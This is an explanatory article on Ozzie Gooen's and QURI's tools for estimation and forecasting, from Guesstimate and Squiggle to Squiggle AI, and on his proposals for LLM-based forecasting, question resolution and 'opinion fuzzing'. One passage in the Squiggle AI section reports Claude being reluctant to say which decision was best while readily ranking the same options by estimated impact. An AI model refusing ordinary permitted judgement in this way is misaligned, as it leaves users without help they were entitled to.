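# Ozzie Gooen's proposals for forecasting, estimating and checking claims with language models

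## Ozzie Gooen, QURI and the estimation tools before language models

Ozzie Gooen is a software developer and researcher who builds tools for estimation and forecasting. In 2019 he founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, which he led full-time until June 2026. He studies how people judge things they can't look up, such as how much good a charity will do per dollar, or whether a war will break out. For more than eight years he worked on tools that left the judging to people. Then in 2024 he began to argue that large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and answer prompts in words or code, could do most of the judging, in systems he called LLM-based epistemic processes.

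He built those tools mainly for two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and rationalists, who gather around the web forum LessWrong, try to reason more accurately in general. Both rely on rough numerical estimates far more than most people do. *Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025) describes QURI's mission as making such tools more accessible and reliable for altruistic causes. Gooen chose this narrow audience because he thought the commercial market was small and suspected that pursuing it would hurt the researchers he wanted to help. The choice also kept QURI tiny. Over the years its full-time staff included Nuño Sempere on research and Slava Matyuhin on software, and by the last year it was mostly Gooen.

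### Fermi estimates and Guesstimate

A Fermi estimate is a rough answer to a question nobody has good data on, built by multiplying or adding guesses about its parts. The standard example, which Squiggle's *Overview* also uses, is the number of piano tuners in New York City. Suppose 8 million people live there, one in 200 owns a piano, and one tuner serves 1,000 pianos. The city would then have 40,000 pianos and 40 tuners.

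All of these guesses are uncertain. A tuner might serve 500 pianos or 3,000, and a single answer of "40" doesn't show that uncertainty. A probability distribution does, by giving the likelihood that the true value falls in any given range. Calculating with distributions is awkward by hand, so people use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Together, the results approximate the distribution of the final estimate.

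Few people did calculations with ranges, and Gooen (2015), in *Guesstimate*, attributed this partly to the tools, which were mostly expensive Excel plugins and statistical programming packages. He had quit his job some months earlier to build a free alternative, Guesstimate, a spreadsheet that runs in a web browser and accepts ranges in its cells. A tutorial, also called *Guesstimate*, explains that a cell can hold a plain value, a set of data, or a 90% interval typed as "6 to 7", and that the sheet draws the links between cells so that a reader can see how the model works. Gooen used it to decide when to leave for meetings and to rebuild a published estimate of how much influence a British politician has.

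### Forecasting questions and Foretold

Estimates like the piano-tuner one are rarely checked against a right answer, but forecasts can be if they are worded carefully. A forecasting question is a question about the future that is precise enough to settle later. "Will these two countries go to war?" is too vague until someone specifies what counts as war and sets a deadline. A question's resolution is the decision, made afterward, about how it turned out.

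Calibration is one common way to judge a forecaster's track record once enough questions have resolved. It is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70% of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should occur. Calibration is hard to judge from a small sample. *Announcing*, the launch post for a trivia game called Devastate, gives the example of a player who was 55% confident in each of four answers and got three right. A perfectly calibrated player would get exactly three out of four about 30% of the time, so the gap between 75% and 55% is weak evidence of underconfidence.

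The Brier score is the average, across questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The score also reflects how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration doesn't measure. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones will get a better score.

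QURI's first forecasting tool was Foretold, which Gooen opened to the public in October 2019 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker (Gooen 2019, *Introducing Foretold.io*). The LessWrong version of the post describes the aim as a general-purpose prediction registry. Small groups could set up their own private communities of questions, which Gooen had found hard to do on existing sites. Metaforecast, a later tool, collected forecasts from other platforms rather than taking its own, and made them searchable. It covered more than 2,100 forecasts from over ten platforms, by the Longterm Wiki's count. It also gave star ratings, and the discussion under *Introducing Metaforecast* proposed that if two platforms carry the same question, a reader should trust the one with more stars. Both tools had stopped working some time before QURI moved to close them formally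 in 2026.

### An argument about automation in 2019

A few months before Foretold opened, Gooen argued about the whole enterprise with Vaniver, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, at a retreat on tools for thinking. They borrowed from double crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for the claims that would change either one's mind.

Vaniver's doubt was about demand. He said prediction markets are easy to run, but most of the places that ought to want them haven't adopted them, for reasons unrelated to a shortage of software engineers. Gooen partly agreed. Some companies that bought forecasts from professional forecasters found them useful, but many received a number like 87% and couldn't connect it to anything else they did.

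Gooen thought that in some areas forecasting cost more than the answers were worth, because somebody has to build the system, write each question, get people to forecast on it and then resolve it. He therefore wanted to generate questions in bulk. Forecasting sites at the time stored each question as a string of text, which made it impractical to ask, for example, how much money and how many staff every effective altruist organisation would have in each of the next ten years. He was experimenting with a knowledge graph instead, a database in which each organisation or country is a formal entity that software can look up. One template could then generate a question for every country's GDP in every year, and bots could answer alongside people. He imagined paying a data scientist perhaps $10,000 for a decent extrapolation program that would issue new forecasts as the data came in.

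Gooen was thinking about automated forecasting five years before his LLM essays, but he didn't expect it to depend on software that processes ordinary language. When Vaniver wondered whether such software could spot badly worded questions, Gooen answered that good templates would make it unnecessary. One observer at the retreat wrote afterwards that neural networks might help turn vague questions into precise ones in 20 or 30 years, but probably not in the next ten. Gooen's plan in 2019 was to structure questions so that simple programs could read them. LLMs later made much of that work unnecessary, since they can read questions without that structure.

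Vaniver remained sceptical about the general market, but during the conversation he grew more hopeful about effective altruism, where a tool that makes a few grantmakers slightly better could affect a great deal of money. LLMs make estimates cheaper to produce, but they don't resolve his original worry that an executive given a figure like 87% doesn't know how to use it.

### Squiggle

Gooen's next large project went back to estimation. Guesstimate worked well for small models and could break down on big ones, so QURI built Squiggle, a programming language for estimates whose inputs and outputs are probability distributions. It opened for early public use in August 2022. Here is a complete Squiggle model, with invented numbers, of the working time that a training workshop might save the people who attend:

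```
attendees = 50 to 200
hoursSavedEach = 2 to 8
hoursSaved = attendees * hoursSavedEach
hoursSaved
```

The first two lines are the guesses, the third multiplies them, and the last, a bare variable name, tells the program to display that variable as the result. QURI's guide to the Squiggle language uses the same pattern. Squiggle's reference page on distributions, *Dist*, defines "to" as shorthand for a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at the first number and its 95th at the second. Someone who writes "50 to 200" is therefore 90% confident that the number of attendees lies in that range, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher.

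A lognormal is a bell curve stretched to the right, which suits quantities that can't go below zero and are occasionally very large. The median of "50 to 200" is 100, because the midpoint is set by ratios and 100 is twice 50 and half of 200. The mean is a little higher, about 109, because the long right tail pulls it up.

The fourth line produces another distribution, which Squiggle draws as a curve. Its median is 400 hours (100 × 4), its mean is about 478, and its 90% interval runs from roughly 150 to 1,070. Somebody working on paper would probably multiply the two low ends and the two high ends and get 100 to 1,600, which is too wide because the two inputs are seldom both extreme in the same direction. This reasoning requires the inputs to be independent, which the model assumes. If people learn less in big workshops, the model is wrong, and Squiggle won't show a warning. The displayed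 figures also vary slightly from run to run because Squiggle uses random samples by default.

Gooen's 2020 overview, *Squiggle*, had set a more ambitious goal than this sort of sum, to let people estimate whole functions where almost no data exists. In Squiggle, an author can write the population of New York as a function of the year, and the program returns a distribution for any year. One short piece of code replaces a long list of separate forecasts, which is another way to get the bulk supply Gooen had wanted in 2019. Squiggle can't do Bayesian inference, which means working backwards from observed data to the likely values of the inputs, and QURI's documentation points anyone with serious data analysis to Python or Julia.

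In August 2023, Gooen announced Squiggle Hub, a website for writing, running and sharing these models, on LessWrong, where he posts as ozziegooen. He pictured one researcher publishing a function for the value of different kinds of AI safety work, and another using it in a model for choosing donations. He also imagined a machine-learning researcher whose software agents wrote large numbers of Squiggle functions. In the announcement, he pointed readers to a single file containing all of Squiggle's documentation, which they could paste into Claude, Anthropic's LLM, for help writing code.

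### Where the experts got stuck

In *Introducing Squiggle AI*, Gooen reports that even highly skilled experts in their own fields frequently struggled with the basic programming and often made errors in their models. He gives no error rate, so the claim rests on his experience of watching many users, and he was introducing a tool meant to help them. His claim is still easy to believe, because the word "to" in the example above rejects any value of zero or less. An expert who thinks a programme might do some harm, and types "-5 to 20", gets an error. The fix is to write `normal({p5: -5, p95: 20})`, which would baffle an epidemiologist who doesn't program.

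QURI had made this harder by moving from Guesstimate, a spreadsheet, to Squiggle, a programming language. According to Squiggle's documentation, it is generally harder to use than Guesstimate, especially for people who don't program. Bigger models needed code, but most of the people with the knowledge to fill them in couldn't write it. Even with his experience, Gooen needed two to three hours to build a model.

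LLMs looked like a way out because they write code, and because Fermi estimates tend to follow familiar patterns and reuse common assumptions, of which a model trained on vast amounts of text has seen plenty. That argument covers only the programming. Gooen's essays of 2024 went a good deal further and proposed handing over much of the judgement as well. By the dates on Gooen's forum profiles, the main texts and releases are these:

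- 21 May 2024: *Scorable Functions*, on forecasts in the form of programs that others can score later.
- 22 May 2024: *Higher-Order Forecasts*, on forecasts about other forecasts.
- 7 June 2024: *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*.
- 26 June 2024: *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics*, which sets out the proposal for LLM-based epistemic processes.
- 28 October 2024: *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs*.
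- 3 January 2025: the release of Squiggle AI, which writes Squiggle models on request.
- 17 December 2025: the release of RoastMyPost, which uses LLMs to check blog posts and other documents.

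## How the proposed system would work

Gooen published the design in June 2024 as a long list of claims that he called preliminary notes. He defines an epistemic process as a set of procedures for doing analysis, often on a very uncertain topic. The process can be one journalist working alone or a large, repeatable arrangement of people and software. An LLM-based epistemic process, or LEP, relies on LLMs for most or all of the work, though he thinks one might begin with LLMs doing about a tenth of it.

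This loose definition suits his view that the change will be gradual. He compares it to self-driving, which starts with light help for the driver and moves to handling most trips with occasional oversight. He would rather ask what percentage of forecasting work LLMs do than when they will overtake people. He also claims that LLMs can do almost every part of a conventional process, though not necessarily cheaply or well.

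### Why LLM judgement is easier to study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether forecasters do better after reading about similar past events. If she studies people, she has to recruit two groups who differ in many ways, and she can't ask anyone to forget what they read and try again. She could instead run the same LLM 500 times with the reading and 500 times without. Other researchers could rerun that version of the model to check her result, and test the next version separately when it comes out. She could also change one instruction at a time, and publish the failures without hurting anyone's feelings. Gooen thinks studying LLMs might be a reasonable method even for someone who only cares about human reasoning, because some findings would probably carry over.

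Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. Gooen claims that an LLM gives the same output for similar inputs if the researcher fixes the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. But in *Opinion Fuzzing* (December 2025), he observes that the same model sometimes answers identical inputs differently. Researchers can deal with this by running the model repeatedly. It is harder to keep a model from knowing an outcome, because even a model restricted to old documents may have learned the outcome in training. Gooen therefore advises against testing LLMs on events from before their release, except rarely.

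The advantages also apply mainly to an LLM without scaffolding, the ordinary software around it such as prompts, databases and interfaces. A working LEP needs scaffolding, and Gooen warns that systems with a lot of it change often, cost a lot to deploy, and can be hard to restore to an earlier state. He therefore wanted some LEPs packaged so that other people could run an exact copy.

### One question from start to finish

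Gooen divides a LEP into thirteen parts and says this is one of many possible divisions. He gives no example that runs through all of them, so the one used here is invented. A small foundation wants to know what OpenAI's revenue will be in 2028, because the answer affects how it invests its endowment.

The system starts with that question and a budget. It collects OpenAI's past revenue, prices and user numbers, plus any private data the foundation can share. It may also ask people. Gooen imagines a LEP identifying an expert who would know something useful, emailing her, and perhaps offering a reward. Another part of the system decides which source to fetch next. Gooen thought data collection hardly needed scientific testing, since it's usually obvious whether a system found the items on a list. The choice between sources is easier to test properly, by making a quick forecast with and without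 each one and measuring the difference in accuracy.

Next the system turns this material into assumptions it can reuse. Some go into a world model, a store of beliefs about people, organisations and events, which might contain code, probabilities or just ten dense pages on how the next decade will go in one region. Others go into a numerical model, perhaps written in Squiggle, that multiplies paying users by price and adds sales to businesses. Gooen recommends combining several estimates made by very different methods. The system can also split the question into smaller problems, such as whether prices will fall, and give them to separate LLM threads. He proposes testing a world model by checking whether a given forecasting LLM becomes more accurate when it can consult the model, and testing a numerical model by how well it estimates some quantity with a fixed number of LLM calls.

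The foundation's question still isn't precise enough to score. A question-writing part might turn it into several questions, such as "Will OpenAI report revenue above $100 billion for 2028?" The forecasting part takes the research and returns a probability, a distribution or a program. After 2028, a resolution part looks up the reported figure. Gooen would test question writing by asking for five questions on a topic, spending the same resources on forecasting each, and judging how useful the results are to the people who wanted them. Forecasts are easier to test because they can be scored once the outcome is known. Metaculus, a large forecasting website, found in *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) that professional forecasters still beat individual bots as of May 2026.

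Once the system has an answer, a presentation part designs the charts, and Gooen proposes judging this part by how often readers misunderstand the results. A distribution part decides whether to send an email, update a dashboard or pass the result to another chatbot. In his example, a morning email recommends a different mutual fund after news at 6 a.m., with an estimated gain of $50 a month. A trusted system could act without explaining, for instance by ordering someone vitamin D supplements after weighing the evidence. Another part suggests options for the system to evaluate, and an orchestration part starts the other parts as needed. Gooen wants the orchestration to be easy to inspect and debug.

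These tests vary a lot in quality because some are more objective than others. A forecast of whether OpenAI will pass $100 billion can be scored against the outcome, regardless of anyone's taste. But "useful questions" and "the dashboard this user would most prefer" need a judge, and Gooen often proposes using another LLM. A LEP could therefore have excellent forecasting scores and still answer questions that aren't useful.

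### Forecasts as programs

A month before the notes, in *Scorable Functions*, Gooen had proposed a format for the forecasts themselves. A scorable function is a program that returns a probabilistic estimate for any input in an agreed range, and that a forecasting platform can score later. His simplest case is a question about whether something will happen during 2024. A forecaster starts at 90% in January and wants to drift down to 10% by December if nothing happens. She could update by hand every week, or write a bot to do it. Or she could give the platform the rule itself:

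probability = 0.9 − 0.8 × (fraction of the year gone)

At midyear this gives 50%. Readers can see the whole path in advance, and the platform stores one line instead of 366 daily forecasts.

The format becomes more useful when the inputs are uncertain too. In one of Gooen's examples, a forecaster submits a function that estimates US inflation in any month from January 2024 to December 2026, given the central bank's interest rate and the unemployment rate. As each month passes, the platform can enter the actual interest and unemployment rates and score the function's distribution for inflation against the actual figure, producing 36 scored forecasts from one submission.

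One commenter doubted that people's views could be expressed as functions. He imagined believing that life expectancy would follow its recent trend until about 2030, when a cure for cancer would add three years in rich countries and later a year and a half in poorer ones. He suggested that this sentence described his view better than any code would. Gooen answered that the sentence expressed no uncertainty, so nobody could score it or combine it with other people's forecasts. He also thought a simple linear or exponential model with the right uncertainty would usually capture about 90% of the benefit.

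In a later comment, Gooen wrote that he had become much less keen on the format because people would ask LLMs for forecasts when they needed them, and the LLMs would do much of the work on the spot. If an LLM can write a decent revenue model in a minute, there's little point in storing one. He still wanted systems to do some work ahead of time and save whatever was hard to find, such as an unusually good source or two considerations that people tend to miss when they estimate OpenAI's revenue. When the foundation asks its question, the system would only have to adapt those findings to the details of the question. He also came to think that rating the whole LLM would matter more than rating any one function.

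### Questions about decisions

Dan Spoko, commenting on the June 2024 notes, accepted that LLMs might write ordinary forecasting questions and answer them fairly accurately. He was more sceptical about conditional questions that describe a real choice, such as "if we do this, will that happen?" He doubted that LLMs would write good ones or judge them accurately, and that anyone would use the answers in a live decision. He thought the approach might work for insurance calculations, because they repeat, but might not work for decisions that have ethical and political sides or need a new idea.

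Gooen replied that scorable functions can handle conditional questions, that people also find such questions hard, and that AIs could probably do at least about as well as people. He asked for a concrete task on which LLMs would fall short. Spoko told a story about a US ambassador. For twenty years, presidents of both parties have failed to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, and a forecast puts the chance of its signing within a year at 10%. The new ambassador then meets every member of parliament and says the United States will owe them if they publicly support the deal. A year later the government signs. Spoko suggested a test in which forecasters get a list of options, some from LLMs and some from people, and see which do best. Gooen conceded that some kinds of human invention would be hard to beat for some time, but thought LLMs could automate much of the more generic strategic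 work, like that of hedge fund researchers.

Gooen's point about functions only answers part of this. A function can compare the options someone gives it, but nobody had listed the ambassador's plan. Scoring is also a problem. If the ambassador meets the members, only the forecast for that choice can be checked against an outcome. A system could therefore be badly wrong about the options nobody chose without lowering its score.

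### Comparing systems with a baseline

A Brier score on its own doesn't show how hard the questions were. Gooen proposed scoring each new LEP against a baseline. The baseline is a simple, fixed LEP that forecasts the same questions at the same time with access to the same data. The example below shows the calculation for two invented questions.

| Outcome | Baseline forecast | Baseline score | New system's forecast | New system's score |
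|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.125 | | 0.100 |

The new system is better by 0.025 on average, even though it did worse on the second question. With two questions, this could easily be luck.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of decomposition on 500 questions at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. Gemini 3 Pro forecast each question twice, once with ordinary research and once with added research and forecasts on three to five subquestions. The average score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 with subquestions. The version with subquestions also scored better in 94.4% of 10,000 random resamples of the questions, just short of the 95% that researchers often ask for. However,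 the agents researched the subquestions two days after the main questions, so they had slightly fresher news. Decomposition probably helps, but this result leaves some doubt.

A baseline also has to be available to everyone. In the discussion under *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, Gooen suggested that public forecasting bots could serve as baselines. Metaculus replied that its simple template bot was public, but the code for Phil Godzin's bot wasn't.

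Another problem with freezing the baseline model is that it goes out of date. Gooen's example is GPT-4, which in 2024 might guess the next year's US GDP reasonably well using web search. In 2030 it would probably do worse, even with search, because its background knowledge would be six years more out of date. A new system could then appear to improve every year only because the baseline was getting worse. Gooen suggested correcting the scores for the baseline model's age, perhaps with a linear adjustment, but had no data on how fast its performance would decline.

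### LLMs as judges

Many of the questions people care about have no official figure to settle them. A question like "Will people generally consider this project a failure in 2026?" needs a judge, and forecasters may end up guessing at the judge's quirks. Gooen proposes naming a particular LEP in the question as the judge and averaging the results of 20 runs. If 14 of the 20 call the project a failure, the result is 0.7, and the question's rules must say how to interpret that number. Forecasters can test the LEP beforehand on made-up news from 2026, so its verdict shouldn't surprise them much.

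This makes the judge predictable, but not necessarily right. Twenty runs average out the differences between runs, but if the model overrates ambitious projects, it will do so in most of the runs. Forecasters would also have a reason to predict the model's judgment even where they think it is wrong. That may be acceptable for a question that nobody could otherwise ask, as long as readers know that the probability refers to the model's judgment.

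Gooen also wanted LEPs to resolve ordinary questions, and to give second opinions on every resolution on sites like Metaculus, so that people could review any judge who made too many errors. In January 2025, he published an early exploration of using AI to resolve questions. A year later, Bosse and colleagues tried automating both writing and resolving questions.

LLM agents with web access turned 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles but also some forecasts of company revenue, into 14,073 draft questions with precise rules for resolution. Other agents rated the drafts for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve them, and only drafts with the top rating on all three went through. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, covering events up to the end of 2025. In January 2026, three Gemini 3 Pro agents resolved each question, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent settled the 131 on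 which they disagreed.

An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. The system had answered two questions wrongly and had failed to annul (throw out) two others that were impossible to settle. The paper estimates the resolver's error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. It estimates that 3.9% of questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, but the interval extends to 8.4%, so the system may not do better than human question writers. Other experts rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or flawed.

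A few months earlier, Ryan Adler, who writes forecasting questions for a living, was more pessimistic about getting leading LLMs to produce solid questions in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025). The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the FutureSearch system discarded almost nine in ten of its drafts, and strict filtering can yield a good set of questions even when the question writer is mediocre.

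Automatic resolution saves a lot of time. Resolving a question carefully by hand took 13 minutes, even with AI help, which would come to about 325 hours for the whole set. This work was one of the burdens Gooen complained about in 2019. Conditional questions, the kind Spoko was worried about, have mostly not been tried yet. Bosse and colleagues list them as perhaps the most promising next step.

The agents also made similar mistakes. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Answering it required searching a database, which the Gemini agents didn't do properly. They found no news of the additions, took this as evidence that there had been none, and got the answer wrong. On their own, they would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. A vote among three agents can't correct a mistake that all three make, and only questions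 on which they disagree go to the tiebreaker.

### Opinion fuzzing

Gooen later proposed dealing with unreliable answers by collecting many more of them and studying how they differ. *Opinion Fuzzing* applies to judgement a software-testing method called "fuzzing", in which programmers feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see what goes wrong. A system puts one question to several models, in 4 to 20 wordings, and prompts them to answer as different people, such as a sceptic or an expert in the field. The system then analyses the spread of answers as well as the average.

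Competitive forecasters already use a simpler version of this. The winner of Metaculus's AI contest for the last quarter of 2024 ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times on each question, dropped the two most extreme of the eight forecasts, and averaged the other six. In a survey of that contest's prize winners, 76% said they had called an LLM repeatedly and taken a median or mean.

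Gooen illustrates the full method with a hypothetical question, whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Combining twenty wordings, five models and four personas takes 400 calls. In his made-up results, the median is 62%, the answers range from 35% to 85%, and asking whether the target "is achievable" raises the estimate by about 12 points. He didn't run this experiment, and the numbers are slightly inconsistent, since four answers are supposed to be above 90% even though the range ends at 85%. Given results like these, a careful user would discount the "achievable" wording, because a target can be achievable without being met. It's less clear what to do if the model gives a lower number when it poses as a policy analyst, because nobody knows which persona is most accurate. Gooen wants the personas tested before he'd recommend making them a core part of the method.

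At late-2025 prices, 400 short calls cost about $3.80 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 cents with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, not counting any background research. That is a small expense for a medical decision or a large grant, but running so many calls is too much trouble for a quick check. Gooen also describes a cheaper version in which one LLM spends 50 calls on a broad sample, looks for oddities, and uses 300 more to investigate them.

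More calls won't remove an error that all the models share. If every answer is 10 points too high because the models learned from the same optimistic articles, and each is also off by a random amount, typically 8 points, then averaging 400 independent draws shrinks the random error to 8/√400, or 0.4 points, but leaves the 10-point error unchanged. The answers might even cluster tightly, which a user could mistake for confidence. Changing the wording seems to produce more variety than asking again. In the FutureSearch test, two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a third, differently prompted agent on about 100, though these disagreements don't show which agent was right.

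Gooen also leaves open what the models should read before they answer. He had built a small tool that plots how far different LLMs agree with a statement, and tried it on the claim that there was at least a 10% chance that *The Economist*'s index would no longer class the US as a democracy by 2030. Showing the models one article changed many of their answers, but showing them critical comments on that article had little effect. If this holds more widely, the first article a system retrieves could affect its answer more than the next few hundred model calls.

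## Squiggle AI and RoastMyPost: how they work and how well

QURI tried out parts of this design in two public tools, Squiggle AI for writing models (January 2025) and RoastMyPost for checking documents (December 2025). Both are scaffolding around ordinary commercial LLMs, so an obvious test is to compare them with the same LLM given a good prompt. Some users did this and found that the tools didn't always do better.

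### How Squiggle AI writes a model

Squiggle AI turns a question in plain English, such as whether a ten-person nonprofit should pay for the messaging service Slack, into a working Squiggle model with notes. At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the writing. QURI had already tried asking Claude and ChatGPT for models without extra software, but the results weren't good enough. Most LLMs had little information about Squiggle, a young language with few users, and didn't reliably write code that ran.

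Much of the engineering went into getting around this. Squiggle AI gives Claude about 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of information about the language. Sending that much text with every request would be expensive, but Anthropic lets developers cache part of a prompt, so it stores the processed text and charges much less to reuse it. QURI also compiled a long list of the mistakes LLMs make in Squiggle. It addressed most of them in the prompts and wrote ordinary code to detect some of the common ones.

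*Introducing Squiggle AI* describes a four-step process. Claude first drafts a model from the user's question, with a few tests built in. The software then runs the draft. If Squiggle returns an error, for example because Claude used "to" with a negative number, Claude tries to fix it and the software runs the code again, until no errors remain. Next, Claude checks the model's results and changes the model if a test has failed or a figure looks suspicious. Last, it documents the variables and tidies the code. The user chooses how many times to run the checking and documenting steps, and can skip them.

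QURI kept the steps separate because LLMs tended to neglect parts of very long prompts, and because Claude often returned no more than about 200 lines at once. The step that fixes code deserves more trust than the one that reviews estimates, because running the code shows whether a fix worked, whereas Claude has only its own sense of what looks odd when it reviews its estimates. In QURI's informal testing, extra rounds of review and documentation seemed to help up to a point. QURI hadn't set up formal evaluations, which it thought would be complex and expensive to run.

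At launch, a full run cost 10 to 35 cents, usually took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, and produced 100 to 200 lines of code. Runs often stalled. QURI later reported on its blog that it had moved the tool to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could write models of about 500 lines, and then to a choice of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Longer models can include more considerations, but they give the user more to check. A user who gets 500 lines in two minutes also lacks the understanding that comes from writing a model by hand, which QURI listed among the problems it hadn't solved.

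### Early results

QURI published a set of unedited examples, typically choosing each from two or three attempts. One compared how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) $1 billion would produce if donated to the Against Malaria Foundation or spent on restoring Notre-Dame cathedral. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. The model estimated 8 million QALYs for the malaria charity and 9,000 for the cathedral, a ratio of almost 900 to 1, so a large error in either number would not change which option came out ahead.

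The Slack estimate is more fragile. It puts the return at about ten times the cost, assuming that a searchable chat history saves each user 1 to 4 hours a month. If the real saving were ten minutes, a fifteenth of that range's midpoint, the subscription would lose money. Anyone who works in an office can probably improve on the assumption, and the number to change is at least visible in the code.

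Gooen was surprised by how willing Claude was to estimate things it wouldn't discuss directly. Claude was sometimes very reluctant to say which of several decisions was best, but when asked to estimate the impact of each and rank them, it did so right away. One published model put the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year. Gooen called this clearly overconfident and included it to show that the system would make unconventional assumptions. This willingness helps with sensitive questions, though a reader could easily think the estimate is better supported than the opinion Claude wouldn't give.

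At launch, QURI had no quantitative measure of how good Squiggle AI's models were, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things. It did have some evidence that people found the tool useful. Gooen's own time per model fell from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. He wrote in a forum comment that much of the challenge in a Fermi estimate is finding a first model and different ways to break the question into quantities, and he thought LLMs were very good at that. About 20 people attended three workshops and strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing code by hand. Over several months, 30 people outside QURI ran it 168 times. At launch prices, those runs would have cost between $17 and $59 in total.

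These are small numbers, and the claim about time saved comes from Gooen, who built the tool. He can probably spot a bad Squiggle model faster than almost anyone, so a beginner might save less time or miss more mistakes.

### The cost of attached bottle caps

A commenter asked for a cost-benefit analysis of an EU rule requiring caps to stay attached to plastic bottles, which is meant to reduce litter and protect sea life. Gooen ran the question through Squiggle AI four times. Two runs used only the commenter's text. For the other two, he added background from Perplexity, an AI search service, because Squiggle AI couldn't search the web. The runs with background estimated a cost of about €5.1 billion and a health benefit of 30 to 3,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each valued at roughly €50,000 to €150,000.

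Even the most favourable end of both ranges leaves the benefit far below the cost:

3,000 QALYs × €150,000 = €450 million, or €0.45 billion

The benefit is only €1.5 million at the unfavourable end. At €150,000 per QALY, the rule would have to produce 34,000 QALYs to break even, about eleven times the top of the range.

Gooen's hunch was that this was reasonable as a first pass, but he trusted the QALY figure least. The software had guessed it directly instead of building it up from parts, and he thought the range was wildly overconfident if it was meant to include sea life. The hundredfold range, from 30 to 3,000, could be wide enough for the health of consumers, which the commenter had asked about. But a QALY measures human health, so the range could still leave out much of the reason for the rule. The agreement between the two runs is only weak evidence for the estimates, because both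 used the same LLM and the same background.

### When a narrow range is a bad sign

A few months before the launch, QURI published *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs*, an essay in which Gooen tried to work out what makes a model good. He took an LLM's quick, informal answer as the baseline and argued that a formal model has to improve on it enough to justify the extra resources. He thought accuracy was arguably the most important quality, but he also wanted readers to be able to follow a model, change its assumptions and check it. The bottle-cap model was fairly easy to check. Gooen could see from its code that the QALY figure was a guess with no calculation behind it.

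Accuracy is harder to see from the code. Gooen suggested that a model's own uncertainty could give some indication of it, provided the model handles uncertainty in a calibrated way. In his example, somebody's gut feeling follows a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 30, while a model's answer centres on 46, with a standard deviation of only 15. The model's narrower spread suggests that it is more accurate. Gooen thought this could help to filter or combine models as an LLM generates them.

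Squiggle AI doesn't meet that condition. At launch, QURI warned that the tool's outputs were often highly overconfident, despite some warnings in the prompts, and told users not to trust its default distributions. In the example above, the model's 90% interval runs from about 21 to 71 (46 ± 1.645 × 15). If its errors actually have a standard deviation of 30, that interval will contain the true value only about 59% of the time. The model would then look twice as precise as the intuitive guess but be no more accurate. Choosing the models with the narrowest spreads could make matters worse by favouring the most overconfident ones.

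Comparing several runs is safer. QURI recommended generating two to four models per question because different runs often produce very different results. If one run gives 21 to 71 and another gives 90 to 140, at least one is badly wrong. A direct test of calibration would use questions with known answers and count how often the 90% intervals contain the right answer. In the essay, Gooen recommended evaluating accuracy on questions with clear answers, but he wasn't sure how well the results would apply to questions without them, which include most cost-effectiveness questions.

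### The Fermi competition

In February 2025, QURI offered $300 for the best Fermi estimate made with or without AI. The announcement, *USD300 Fermi Model Competition*, asked for creative uses of AI more than careful research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each entry three times on four criteria, and QURI averaged the runs. Surprise counted for 40% of the total and the other three criteria for 20% each. The scores below, from *Evaluation Results*, are for the entries that placed first, second and seventh out of eight.

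| Entrant | Surprise | Relevance | Robustness | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dmartin89 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| kairos_ | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| niplav | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 |

The winning entry estimated that climate migration would lead to nearly 300,000 additional patents, worth about $148 billion, over 30 years. Niplav estimated how many person-years people had spent on AI research, writing a Squiggle model by hand and then improving it with Squiggle AI. Claude gave niplav the same scores for robustness and quality as the runner-up, but niplav's result was much less surprising. Without the surprise score, kairos_ would have won and niplav would have roughly tied for third.

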